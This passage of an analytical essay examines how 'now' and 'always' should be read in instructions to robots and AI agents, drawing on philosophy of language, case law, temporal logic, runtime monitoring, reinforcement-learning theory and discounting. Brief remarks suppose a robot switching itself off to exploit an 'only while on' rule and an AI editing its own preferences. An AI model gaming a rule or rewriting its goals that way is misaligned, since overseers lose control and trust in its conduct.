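Another proposal, defended in *Who Is I?* (Corazza, Fish and Gorvett, 2002), is that social conventions determine which time "now" refers to, whatever the individual speaker intends. As Briciu summarises it, "now" conventionally refers to the time of writing in letters and postcards, and to the time of playback when callers hear a recorded message. In Michaelson's related theory, "now" always refers to the time of the context, but the medium determines what counts as that time. Such conventions develop because people need to coordinate. Several ways of using "now" would work in a new medium, but once one becomes common, everybody has a reason to follow it.

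The two video wills are the main objection to the convention view. Both use the same medium, but "today" refers to the day of recording in one and the day of viewing in the other. Michaelson answers that no single convention for video wills has emerged yet. Radulescu sees no reason why each medium should end up with only one convention.

Instructions for robots seem more like video wills than phone greetings. The manager's file might contain "We are now testing the entry system", which readers would naturally date to the time of writing. It might also include "Refuse entry to anyone now on the banned list", which many would apply to anyone on the list when that person arrives.

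Michaelson uses a test that can be adapted to check for a convention. Suppose Eliot's recorded greeting begins "I am not here right now" and then adds that Eliot is at home at the moment of the call. The greeting sounds contradictory, which suggests that "now" on an answering machine means the time of the call rather than merely hinting at it. A comparable sentence for the robot is "Refuse entry to anyone now on the banned list, even if we later take them off it." This makes sense and favours the writing formula, so the wording of an entry rule, at least, doesn't yet force readers to use the time of application.

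*I'm Here Now, But I Won't Be Here* (Connolly, 2017) keeps Kaplan's theory and denies that the greeting literally means what callers learn from it. Instead, it explains the message by make-believe. Callers pretend that the person who recorded it is speaking at the other end of the line, and the pretence conveys something true. Similarly, the warehouse staff might imagine the manager standing at the door in September and pointing to the list, so they refuse Ben although the sentence literally concerns Ada. Michaelson objects to non-literal explanations in general, on the grounds that a caller who doesn't connect "now" with the time of playback has failed to understand the sentence at a basic level, rather than just missed a hint. The question matters for a robot because its programmer has to choose whether it follows only literal meanings. If it does, then on Connolly's explanation it would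 refuse Ada.

### How courts have read "now"

Legislators write instructions that officials may apply decades later, so judges have had to choose between readings like these. In *Carcieri v. Salazar* (2009), the US Supreme Court considered the Indian Reorganization Act of 1934, which allows the Secretary of the Interior to take land into trust for Indians. The Act's definition of "Indian" includes members of "any recognized Indian tribe now under Federal jurisdiction". The Secretary had agreed to take 31 acres in Rhode Island into trust for the Narragansett Tribe, which the federal government formally recognised only in 1983. The state's governor, Donald Carcieri, argued that "now" meant 1934.

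The government replied that "now" was ambiguous and could refer to the time when the Secretary uses the power. A federal appeals court had accepted this reading. In the notation above, the dispute was between UnderJurisdiction(x, 1934) and UnderJurisdiction(x, t). If the tribe came under federal jurisdiction only after 1934, it was in Ben's position.

The Supreme Court ruled for the governor. Justice Clarence Thomas's majority opinion held that "now" unambiguously meant 1934. Thomas relied on the word's ordinary meaning at the time and on other parts of the Act, where Congress had written "now or hereafter" to include the future. He also cited a 1936 letter in which the Commissioner of Indian Affairs had explained that the phrase referred to the date of the Act.

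Justice Stephen Breyer joined the majority opinion but wrote separately that "now" could, as a matter of language, extend beyond 1934, and that the Act's history settled the question. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented because the Act also allows the Secretary to take land for a tribe, and its definition of "tribe" doesn't contain "now". The most persuasive evidence for the majority's reading is the contrast with "now or hereafter" elsewhere in the Act, not any general rule about "now". If the manager's other instructions contained phrases like "on the list now or later", the same argument would favour refusing Ada.

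Many common-law countries treat statutes as "always speaking", a principle that favours the moving reading. Under Canada's Interpretation Act, for example, what a law expresses in the present tense applies to circumstances as they arise. By that principle, "refuse entry to anyone who is on the banned list" would apply to Ben in September.

The Canadian principle is compatible with *Carcieri* because the principle concerns the present tense, while the American decision depended on the word "now". If the present tense already covers later circumstances, a reader may suppose that a drafter who adds "now" wants to exclude them. A manager who wants the robot to use the list that is current when it acts might therefore do better to leave "now" out.

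British courts also use the phrase "always speaking" when they ask whether old words cover new things. In *R v Ireland* (1997), the House of Lords held that "bodily harm" in an Act of 1861 could include psychiatric illness. If the banned list was on paper in March and in a database by September, this principle would allow the robot to treat the database as the list. It wouldn't determine whether the robot should use the names from March or September.

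### Does a language model know what day it is?

The application formula works only if the robot has access to the date or consults a list that someone keeps current. Earlier examples gave the robot a clock, but a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, doesn't have one. The software around it has to supply the date or a tool for finding it. Otherwise, the model can only estimate the date from its training text, which ends at some cutoff date.

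That estimate may be too early. *Set the Clock* (Zhao et al., 2024) tested models on questions whose answers change from year to year. Llama 2, whose training text ran to 2022, mostly gave answers that were correct for earlier years, such as 2019. Further training could move its answers towards 2022. Llama 2 is an older model, and the test measured which year's facts it used, not what date it would give if asked.

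Telling a model the date doesn't always correct the error. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported that an early version of Google's Gemini 3 rejected his statement that the year was 2025. When he showed it articles and images from that year, it called them fake. It accepted the date after he turned on its search tool. Karpathy suspected that this version had outdated background instructions. This is a single anecdote, so it doesn't show how often newer models make this mistake.

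Suppose a model controls the warehouse door, has the application formula, and can look up who was on the list on any date. If it still has 1 March as the current date in September, it will replace t with 1 March, refuse Ada and admit Ben. A robot with the writing formula would do the same. An inspector who saw only the refusals couldn't tell whether the model had the wrong formula or the wrong date. The manager can avoid this problem by having ordinary software look up each visitor in the current list and pass only the result to the model.

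### What gives an AI system's "now" its meaning?

If an engineer programs the robot with one of the three formulas, the robot's software determines how it applies Banned. A system trained on examples has no such formula to inspect. If such a system prints "Ben is now on the banned list", do the words mean what they would if the manager had written them?

Cappelen and Dever (2021) approach this kind of question in *Making AI Intelligible* through an imaginary bank customer, Lucie. A neural network called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550, and the bank refuses her a mortgage. Lucie asks what makes "550" an assessment of her creditworthiness. She can't find the answer in the network's calculations, which are only long sequences of numbers. The bank points to the network's training, in which programmers repeatedly compared its outputs with scores that human assessors had given to past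 customers. With different training data, the same program might have predicted political affiliation.

Cappelen and Dever defend an externalist answer, on which facts outside the system, such as its causal history, help determine what its outputs mean. They think existing externalist theories depend too heavily on features of human beings, and they try to generalise them. An externalist would have to examine how the door system acquired its "now", including whether its trainers scored its answers against the list for each example's day or against one fixed copy. A later section covers cases where such examples fit more than one rule.

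*AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever, 2024) adds that a system can produce correct English without its words having their English meanings. It could use our words to express contents that no human language has, or contents that are neither true nor false. The paper is exploratory and argues only that this is possible. It doesn't show that any existing system means something unusual by "now".

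Cappelen and Dever also suggest how people might communicate with such a system without sharing its contents. They look for a "bridge", a systematic way to pair each of its contents with one of ours. One example uses David Lewis's theory, which says that the content of "I am hungry" is the property of being hungry. A property isn't true or false, but someone who rejects Lewis's theory can pair the property of being hungry with the claim that the speaker is hungry.

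One could do the same for times. Suppose the door system's content is just the property of being a time at which Ben is on the list. An observer who knows when the system used that content can pair it with the claim that Ben is on the list on 1 September. Each entry in the system's log should therefore include both the date from a reliable clock and the date the system used. If the system was still using a date in March by mistake, comparing the two dates will show why it refused Ada.

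### When is the meaning determinate?

If nobody had joined or left the list between March and September, all three formulas would have required the same refusals, and the manager's instruction would have been clear enough to follow without choosing between them. The engineer could therefore test an instruction for ambiguity by making up a list that changes between the three dates. If the formulas then require refusing different people, the engineer needs something besides the word "now" to choose between them.

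On an answering machine, the convention is strong enough to settle which moment "now" picks out. In *Carcieri*, the wording of the rest of the Act settled it for the majority, though Breyer also needed the Act's history. A rule of interpretation can settle it if everyone accepts the rule in advance. The writer's intention can settle it if she considered that the list might change and the people who apply the instruction can find out what she decided. But if she never considered a change, and no convention or surrounding text settles the question, there is probably no fact about whether her sentence required the robot to refuse Ada or Ben.

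In that case, an engineer who writes Banned(x, 1 March) or Banned(x, t) makes the rule more specific than the manager did. The engineer should ask her in June which people she wants to keep out. She can then choose a formula, even if her sentence of 1 March didn't specify one.

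## What period does "always" cover, and can anyone tell that it was met?

Even when everyone agrees which moment "now" picks out, "always" leaves open when the period begins and when it ends. The order "always keep the door closed" has at least four candidate ranges:

| Range | With a time argument | With operators |
|---|---|---|
| All times | ∀t Closed(door, t) | H closed ∧ G closed |
| From the order on | ∀t (t ≥ now → Closed(door, t)) | G closed |
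| While the robot is on | ∀t (t ≥ now ∧ On(robot, t) → Closed(door, t)) | G (on → closed) |
| Until someone withdraws the order | ∀t (t ≥ now ∧ ¬∃s (now ≤ s ≤ t ∧ Withdrawn(order, s)) → Closed(door, t)) | closed W withdrawn |

W is U ("until") without the requirement that the second formula ever become true. With U, if nobody ever withdrew the order, a robot would violate the formula even if it kept the door closed forever. Ghari (2021), in *A temporal logic of epistemic and normative justifications*, also reads W as "unless".

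Now suppose that the supervisor gives the order at 09:00 and withdraws it at 15:00, and that the robot is off from 12:00 to 13:00. The door is open for a single minute that day. Whether the robot has obeyed depends on the range and on when that minute falls:

| Door open only at | All times | From the order on | While the robot is on | Until withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:30 | Violated | Met | Met | Met |
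| 12:30 | Violated | Violated | Met | Violated |
| 16:00 | Violated | Violated | Violated | Met |

A robot can't change at 09:00 whether a door was open at 08:30, so "all times" suits a claim about the door better than an order. Limiting the range to times when the robot is switched on has the same weakness as OnDuty(robot, t) had earlier, and a robot that can switch itself off can exploit that weakness.

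### At which state does one test the formula?

Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli, who developed temporal logic as a tool for verifying programs, distinguished two ways of applying a formula to a trace. On the anchored semantics, a trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first state. On the floating semantics, the formula must be true at every state. The same formula can then make quite different demands:

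| Formula | Anchored | Floating |
|---|---|---|
| closed | The door is closed at the start | The door is always closed |
| X closed | The door is closed one minute after the start | The door is closed at every minute after the start |
| F closed | The door is closed at some time | The door is closed again and again, without end |
| G closed | The door is always closed | The door is always closed |

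The row for X closed shows the two readings of "close the door now". The anchored semantics gives the fixed reading if the trace begins when the supervisor speaks, and the floating semantics gives the moving reading if the robot consults the order every minute.

For a formula without past operators, floating semantics has the same effect as putting `G` in front and using anchored semantics. An author can therefore write "always" into the formula or rely on floating semantics to supply it. But a formula that relies on floating semantics changes meaning when it is moved to a tool that uses anchored semantics. If the formula is just `closed`, that tool will check only whether the door is closed in the first state, and will pass a robot that opens it a minute later.

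*A First-Order Logic Characterization of Safety and Co-Safety Languages* (Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues, 2022) uses the anchored semantics, except that it tests formulas containing only past operators at the last state of a finite trace. At that state, H closed means that the door has been closed so far. Under anchoring, the starting point of the trace also matters. If the robot's log starts at 08:00, an hour before the order, G closed is false because the door was open at 08:30.

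### What G means on a finite trace

The period that `G closed` covers ends at the last state of a finite trace and never ends on an infinite one. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues mention that the last state might represent the termination of a program or the end of a data stream.

A robot's log can also end because an engineer printed it at noon, in which case G closed means only that the robot hasn't violated the order yet. If the log ends because the shift is over, G closed means that the robot kept the order for the whole shift. The formula and the trace may be identical in both cases, so the engineer has to know why the log ends.

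Finite traces make some bounded periods easy to express. In Greenman and colleagues' example, a philosopher who wants ice cream has to eat it before it melts. If the trace ends when the ice cream melts, G (wants → F eats) is enough. On an infinite trace, the specification needs another proposition, "melted", and must state that the ice cream starts out unmelted, melts at some time and then stays melted. The original requirement becomes that whenever a philosopher wants ice cream before it melts, the philosopher also eats it before it melts.

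G X closed can never be true on a finite trace, because the last state has no next state. Under the moving reading, a robot that consulted "close the door now" at every state would therefore always fail. LTLf, the finite-trace version of LTL, has a "weak next" operator for such cases, which is true at the last state whatever formula it is applied to.

The formulas GF closed and FG closed also differ only if the trace is infinite. A door that keeps opening and closing forever satisfies GF closed but not FG closed. On a finite trace, both formulas mean that the door is closed at the last state, because F closed and G closed both reduce to closed there.

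### Goals that an agent can finish

Agent designers call "close the door" an achievement goal because it describes a state to reach, and "keep the door closed" a maintenance goal because it describes a state to preserve. An agent built only for achievement goals handles "keep the door closed" badly.

GOAL, which de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues introduced in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, is one such programming language. A GOAL agent has a database of beliefs and a database of goals, and the goals may not include anything that follows from the beliefs. Once the robot believes that the door is closed, it can no longer have the goal `closed`. This is right for "close the door" but wrong for "keep the door closed", because the robot loses the goal just when it should start guarding the door.

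A maintenance goal has to remain in force even while its condition is true. An agent can pursue it reactively, by closing the door whenever it finds the door open, or proactively, by locking the door before a storm. A reactive robot acts only after a violation, so it satisfies G closed only if the door is never open. It can guarantee something like G (¬closed → X closed), which lets the door be open for a minute at a time. A supervisor who would accept that should write the weaker formula into the specification.

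The two kinds of goals also combine differently. De Boer and colleagues allow an agent to have the goals of being at home and being at the movies, even if it can't be in both places at once, because it might reach them one after the other. Similarly, some traces satisfy F open ∧ F closed, but none satisfies G open ∧ G closed.

### Violations show up, satisfaction doesn't

Suppose the robot has kept the door closed for a year. It may still open the door tomorrow, so nobody can say yet whether the trace satisfies G closed. But if the robot opened the door for one minute in March, the trace violates G closed, whatever the robot does later.

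G closed is a safety property. As Cimatti and colleagues define the term, every trace that violates a safety property has a finite beginning that guarantees the violation, however the trace continues. For a co-safety property, such as F closed, every trace that satisfies the property has a finite beginning that guarantees it will be satisfied, whatever follows.

A runtime monitor is a program that reads a trace while the system is producing it. One common design returns three verdicts. The verdict is "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Suppose the door is closed at minutes 0 and 1, open at minute 2 and closed at minute 3:

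| Formula | After minute 0 | After minute 1 | After minute 2 | After minute 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G closed | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | False | False |
| F open | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | True | True |
| X closed | Inconclusive | True | True | True |
| GF closed | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

A monitor can never return "true" for G closed. It can never return "true" or "false" for GF closed, because any finite record can continue in a way that satisfies the formula or violates it.

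"Always" is easier to confirm over some periods than others. If the door stays closed until the supervisor withdraws the order, the verdict on closed W withdrawn then becomes "true". The verdict on G (on → closed) remains inconclusive even while the robot is off, since someone may switch it on again.

Monitoring a safety property can take little memory. Cimatti and colleagues cite an older result that any safety property expressible in LTL can be written as G α, where the only temporal operators in α are past ones. The monitor tests α at each new state and returns "false" if it fails. For the rule "open the door only if someone has asked", α is open → P asked, where P means "now or at some earlier time", and the monitor needs to store only whether anyone has asked.

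### Learning to obey "always"

A year of obedience is still evidence that the robot will go on obeying. The strength of that evidence matters most for robots that learn by reinforcement learning. Such a learner tries actions in an environment and learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process, in which the present state and the chosen action determine the probability of each next state. The learner isn't given these probabilities. If its objective is an LTL formula, it searches for the policy with the highest probability of satisfying the formula.

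Suppose the robot can hold the door with either of two latches, A and B. One never fails. The other has a one-in-a-million chance of failing each minute, and once it fails the door stays open for good. In training, an engineer can reset the door. The robot has 10,000 minutes to practise, about a week. Even if it spends all of them on the faulty latch, the chance that it sees no failure is

(1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.99.

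Yet the chance that the faulty latch holds for n minutes falls towards zero as n grows, so a robot that relies on it for ever will violate G closed with probability 1, after nearly two years on average. The two latches almost certainly look the same in training, but relying on the latch is the best possible policy if it is sound and the worst if it is faulty.

The usual standard for a learner is to be probably approximately correct (PAC). For any margin ε and risk δ, the learner must find a policy within ε of the best one, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a finite number of trial steps. That number may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that a learner can meet this standard for an LTL objective in a polynomial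 number of steps if and only if the formula is finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed H, the first H states of a trace always settle whether the trace satisfies it. X closed is finitary, but G closed and F closed are not.

Their proof uses pairs of environments much like a warehouse where latch A is faulty and another where latch B is. A learner that has seen no failure can't tell which one it is in. It can only guess, and in at least one of the two it will be right no more than half the time. Yang and colleagues conclude that it needs at least

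log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

steps, where p is the chance of the event that it has to see. For a risk of 5% and a latch that fails once in a million minutes, this is about 2.3 million minutes, or more than four years. If p is one in a billion, the figure is a thousand times larger. Since p can be as small as one likes, no number of steps is enough for every environment. A simulator that can start from any state doesn't remove the obstacle, because the theorem covers learners that have one.

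Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on a small environment of this kind, with values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001. The number of steps needed for a 90% chance of learning a nearly optimal policy kept rising as p fell.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety properties. Under their slightly different standard, the learner outputs a policy after every step, and at most N of these policies may be bad. In the latch example, the failure rate can be set so low that the first 2N + 1 steps will probably show no failure in either warehouse. The learner then sees the same thing in both, so it behaves the same way in both. No policy is nearly optimal in both, so each of its 2N + 1 policies is bad in at least one. N bad policies in each warehouse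 would account for only 2N of them, so the learner must exceed the limit in at least one warehouse.

Alur and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a lack of robustness. If a latch that never fails is given a tiny chance of failing, the highest probability of satisfying G closed with it drops from 1 to 0. No estimate of the failure rate is accurate enough to rule out a chance that small.

### Replies to the impossibility result

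The theorem concerns learners that must succeed in every environment, but an engineer usually knows something about the one at hand. PAC algorithms exist if she knows the smallest probability among the possible transitions. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) instead uses the recurrence time, which is roughly how long the system takes to settle into a set of states that it never leaves and to visit each of them twice. If she knows this time, the number of samples the algorithm needs grows only polynomially.

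They also show how to bound the recurrence time from the smallest probability alone, but the bound can be very loose. For the latches, with two states (closed and open), a smallest probability of one in a million and ε = 0.1, the recurrence time is about 2.3 million minutes, while the bound is about 12 trillion minutes.

A more basic worry is how anyone would know this. A manufacturer's records might show that every latch of this type either never fails or fails at least as often as once in a million minutes, but a week of trials can't. Alur and colleagues report that existing algorithms work well in practice, and suggest that realistic environments have additional structure that makes learning possible. This is consistent with the theorem, but good results in training still don't show that the robot has learned to keep the door closed for ever.

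Another reply is to change the objective by discounting, so that later times count for less. Suppose each minute with a closed door earns a reward of 1, and each minute counts 1% less than the one before. If the total is scaled so that a perfect score is 1, the faulty latch scores 0.9999. PAC algorithms exist for discounted rewards, but in this example the task is easy because the objective hardly distinguishes the two latches. Perez and colleagues object that discounted versions of LTL differ significantly in meaning from the original.

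Average reward, the long-run share of minutes in which the door is closed, distinguishes the two latches. The sound latch scores 1 and the faulty one scores 0, since the door stays open once the latch fails. But Alur and colleagues point out that the impossibility also returns with average reward. If someone closed the door again a minute after each failure, the faulty latch would score about 0.999999 even though G closed would be false.

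Several methods use rewards with an adjustable parameter, such as the discount factor. If the factor is close enough to 1, the policy that earns the most reward is also best for the original formula. The threshold depends on the unknown probabilities, so the engineer can't tell whether she has set the parameter correctly. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) treats such objectives as proxies for the LTL objective, which they match only in a limit that no setting reaches. A more recent method of this kind, in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), combines a flexible reward structure with its own discounting mechanism.

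A weaker guarantee than PAC is that an algorithm converges to the best policy given unlimited trials. Alur and colleagues left it open whether any algorithm does this for every LTL objective. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) credits Le and colleagues with the first such algorithm, in 2024. Their algorithm converts the formula into average rewards and solves a series of discounted problems with discount factors that approach 1.

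Palasamudram and colleagues' own algorithm avoids rewards and works in stages. In stage k, it assumes that no possible transition has a probability below 1/2ᵏ, and it uses 1/2ᵏ as both its margin and its risk. For the latches, the assumption becomes correct at stage 20, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. From then on, each stage has a PAC guarantee. Once the margin is smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best, any policy within the margin is one of the best. The risks of all the stages add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. The proof covers objectives of the form "reach a certain state at some time", and Palasamudram and colleagues use known conversions to extend it to all of LTL.

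So the robot will eventually settle on the right latch and keep to it. But an engineer who doesn't know the failure rate can't tell whether this has happened yet. "The robot has the right policy for good" is a claim of the form FG, which no monitor could confirm.

Other recent results restrict the problem. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives sample bounds for objectives that require returning to certain states again and again, for a learner that can sample from any state. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) considers a special class of environments. None of this overturns the 2021 theorem, and no finite number of trials yet gives a guarantee for G closed in an unknown environment.

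The supervisor might reply that "always" meant a limited period, such as the next ten years. The order would then be finitary. It would be a conjunction of about 5.3 million clauses, one for each minute, and a PAC algorithm exists for it. The guarantee may still require a lot of testing. If she accepts a 1% chance that the latch fails within the ten years, its chance of failing must be below about two in a billion per minute. A test with a 95% chance of exposing a worse latch takes about 1.6 billion minutes, which is 3,000 years with one latch or three years with a thousand.

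## What happens when "now" enters a utility function or a learned goal?

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. In the latch example, each minute with a closed door counted 1% less than the minute before. This kind of discounting brings "now" into an agent's preferences even if nobody has written the word, because the agent counts delays from the present, which keeps moving. An agent can therefore change which of two dated outcomes it prefers without learning anything new about either.

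### Indexical and dated utilities

In *Indexical utility*, Spohn (2024) illustrates this with $100, which has a utility of 10 for him if it comes in a week and 11 if it comes in six days. On 1 November, "in a week" means 8 November, so $100 on 8 November has a utility of 10. On 2 November, the same payment is six days away, so its utility is 11.

| Outcome | Utility on 1 November | Utility on 2 November |
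|---|---|---|
| $100 in a week | 10 | 10 |
| $100 in six days | 11 | 11 |
| $100 on 8 November | 10 | 11 |

The first two rows show indexical utilities, which are the values of outcomes described relative to the present. These stay the same overnight. The last row shows the utility of an eternal proposition, which is one that names its date. This utility rises overnight, although Spohn has learned nothing about the money and his tastes haven't changed.

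Spohn uses the distinction to resolve a puzzle in economics. Economists who follow Paul Samuelson's 1937 model of discounting assume that a person's tastes stay constant, yet they also treat discounting as a prime example of changing preferences. Both descriptions are correct, because the indexical utilities are constant and the dated ones change.

Neither kind of utility is always more basic. Filing a tax return has a fixed deadline, while having a supply of medicine matters from now on. To convert one kind into the other, an agent needs a belief about today's date, like the belief that got Perry's professor to his meeting.

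If the agent is unsure of the date, Spohn's rule is to take an average, weighted by probability. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that today is 1 or 2 November. Then $100 on 8 November has a utility of

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 11 = 10.5.

The rule assumes that he doesn't care what day it is for its own sake, and that the prospect of getting $100 on 8 November gives him no evidence about today's date.

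### A preference that reverses

Suppose an agent can choose between $100 on day 10 and $120 on day 11. It multiplies each sum by 1/(1 + delay in days), which is the simplest form of hyperbolic discounting. A second agent multiplies each sum by 0.9 for each day of delay, which is exponential (or geometric) discounting.

| Discount | Day of judgement | Value of $100 on day 10 | Value of $120 on day 11 | Preferred |
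|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 + delay) | Day 0 | 100/11 ≈ 9.09 | 120/12 = 10 | $120 |
| 1/(1 + delay) | Day 10 | 100 | 120/2 = 60 | $100 |
| 0.9 a day | Day 0 | 34.9 | 37.7 | $120 |
| 0.9 a day | Day 10 | 100 | 108 | $120 |

The hyperbolic agent values the payments equally on day 6 and prefers the $100 after that. Viewed from day 0, the extra day's wait reduces a payment's value by only a twelfth, but by day 10 it reduces it by half. For the exponential agent, an extra day always reduces the value by 10%. An exponential agent can still be impatient, since with a factor of 0.8 it would prefer the $100 on both days.

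People show the same pattern. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

A trader could exploit the reversal. If the hyperbolic agent is due to get $100 on day 10, it will pay up to 91 cents on day 0 to swap that for $120 on day 11. On day 10, it will pay up to $40 to swap back. It ends up with the original $100, minus both fees. An agent that foresaw the second trade would refuse the first.

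The example assumes that the agent can't borrow. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) point out in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* that an agent who can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate i will discount money by a factor of 1/(1 + i) per period. It could wait for the $120 and borrow against it if it wanted money sooner. This doesn't apply to time with the door closed, which can't be borrowed.

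### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Economists distinguish three properties that exponential discounting combines. They are easiest to define with three claims about an agent:

- A: on day 0, it prefers $120 on day 11 to $100 on day 10.
- B: on day 0, it prefers $120 on day 1 to $100 on day 0.
- C: on day 10, it prefers $120 on day 11 to $100 on day 10.

Stationarity requires A and B to be both true or both false, so moving both payments by the same number of days makes no difference when the day of judgement stays the same. Time invariance requires the same of B and C, where the payments and the day of judgement move together. Time consistency requires it of A and C, where the day of judgement moves but the payments keep their dates. An agent has one of these properties only if the two statements agree for all payments and all shifts.

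Any two of the properties imply the third. If A always matches B, and B always matches C, then A always matches C, and the other two cases work the same way. No single property implies another, as these agents show:

| Weight given to a payment | A | B | C | Property that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 + delay) | True | False | False | Time invariance |
| 1/(1 + date), where the date is the day's number | True | False | True | Time consistency |
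| 0.9 per day of delay before day 10, and 0.5 per day of delay when judging from day 10 on | True | True | False | Stationarity |
| 0.9 per day of delay | True | True | True | All three |

As Spohn notes, time invariance is the constancy of indexical utility. An agent's preferences are time-invariant if they use the moving reading of "now" and otherwise stay the same. The agent in the second row always counts days from day 0, so it uses the fixed reading. Its preferences between dated payments never reverse, even though its weights have the same hyperbolic shape.

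A researcher who asks people about A and B in a single session can find violations of stationarity. To predict that these people will change their minds on day 10, the researcher must also assume time invariance. The economist Yoram Halevy says most of the literature has made this assumption. In 2015 he tested stationarity, time invariance and time consistency. According to Spohn's summary, only 45–60% of Halevy's subjects had time-invariant preferences, and about 80% of those also satisfied stationarity and therefore time consistency. So for many people a reversal may reflect a change in taste as well as the shape of their discounting.

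### Which discounts are time consistent?

Suppose an agent weights rewards only by their delay, and let w(n) be the weight of a reward n days away. On day 0 it compares rewards on days n and n + 1 by the ratio w(n + 1)/w(n). A day later both are a day closer, and it compares them by w(n)/w(n − 1). For the agent never to change its mind, these ratios must be equal for every n, so each day of delay must multiply the weight by the same factor. This is exponential discounting, and Robert Strotz showed in the 1950s that it is the only time-consistent discounting of this kind.

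Lattimore and Hutter extend the result to agents whose discounting can change with age. Such an agent is time consistent if and only if, at every age, its weights for future rewards are proportional to the weights it gave those same dates at the start. Any set of weights attached to dates meets this condition, so an agent could count rewards on every Tuesday double without ever reversing a preference.

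The same contrast applies to cut-offs. An agent that counts all rewards before a certain date equally, and none afterwards, is time consistent. An agent that counts only the next H steps is not, because its cut-off moves. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of an agent that counts only the present step and the next one. At each step it can either collect a reward and finish or wait. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. At the first step, the agent plans to wait once and collect 2/3. At the second step, it also counts the 3/4 available at the third, so it waits again. This repeats at every step, so it never collects a reward. An agent that discounts exponentially by a factor of 0.9 per step collects at the third step, because that reward has the highest discounted value (0.61, compared with 0.60 for the second step and 0.58 for the fourth).

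Lattimore and Hutter remark that game-playing programs often look a fixed number of moves ahead but rarely show serious inconsistencies, presumably because few games reward this kind of waiting. They also prove that small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors in an exponential discount, can make the agent do only slightly worse by the standards it had at the start.

### Does uncertainty about the date require exponential discounting?

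Spohn has a different argument for exponential discounting, which doesn't mention reversals. It starts from an agent that is unsure what day it is. Let u(n) be the utility of getting $100 n days from now, and let v(t) be the utility of getting it on date t. The agent knows only that t is either n or n + 1 days away, with probabilities x and 1 − x, neither of them zero. By the averaging rule,

v(t) = x u(n) + (1 − x) u(n + 1)

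v(t + 1) = x u(n + 1) + (1 − x) u(n + 2).

Let r(n) be u(n + 1)/u(n), the fraction of the utility that is left after one more day's delay. The ratio v(t + 1)/v(t) would be r(n) if the agent knew that t was n days away, and r(n + 1) if it knew that t was n + 1 days away. Spohn also assumes that the ratio equals one of these two values even when the agent doesn't know the date. He sees no reason why the discount rate should vary with the agent's uncertainty.

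Dividing the second equation by the first shows that v(t + 1)/v(t) is a weighted average of r(n) and r(n + 1), with both weights positive. Such an average can equal r(n) or r(n + 1) only if the two numbers are equal. So r(n) = r(n + 1) for every n, which means each day of delay multiplies the utility by the same factor.

The assumption can be tested on the hyperbolic agent. For it, $100 has a utility of 50 in one day, 33.3 in two days and 25 in three days. Suppose it thinks t is equally likely to be one or two days away. Then

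v(t) = (50 + 33.3)/2 ≈ 41.7

v(t + 1) = (33.3 + 25)/2 ≈ 29.2,

and the ratio is 0.70. The assumption requires either 33.3/50 ≈ 0.667 or 25/33.3 = 0.75, so the agent violates it. Yet the agent has only applied Spohn's own averaging rule, and nothing in the calculation is incoherent. If it becomes 90% sure that t is one day away, the ratio falls to about 0.672. The ratio does vary with the agent's uncertainty, and there is a reason for this. The agent now thinks it more likely that it faces the steeper part of its discount.

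The ratio v(t + 1)/v(t) need not be 0.667 or 0.75, even though the agent knows its discount would be one of those if it learned the date. The ratio compares two averages, and an average need not equal any of the values that go into it. For example, someone who will get $10 or $20 on a coin toss has an expected payoff of $15.

Spohn denies that his assumption begs the question, since his argument also needs the averaging rule. It does, but given that rule, the assumption holds exactly when r(n) = r(n + 1). A hyperbolic discounter can accept the rule, reject the assumption and remain consistent about everything except its future choices. Spohn is unsure whether the argument adds much to the older ones. The distinction between indexical and dated utilities doesn't depend on this argument.

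### Would an agent rewrite "now" as a date?

Miller and Yampolskiy ask what an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system with broad abilities at or above human level, would do if its preferences were time inconsistent. Such an agent would disagree with its later self, as two people might disagree. It could still be rational as economists define the term, since its preferences on each day may be complete and orderly.

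People in this position can be naive or sophisticated. A naive person plays video games today and sincerely plans to clean his room tomorrow, then makes the same plan the next day. A sophisticated person foresees that he will keep putting it off, and may promise to pay his roommate $1,000 if the room is still dirty tomorrow night. An AI system might also be able to edit its preferences.

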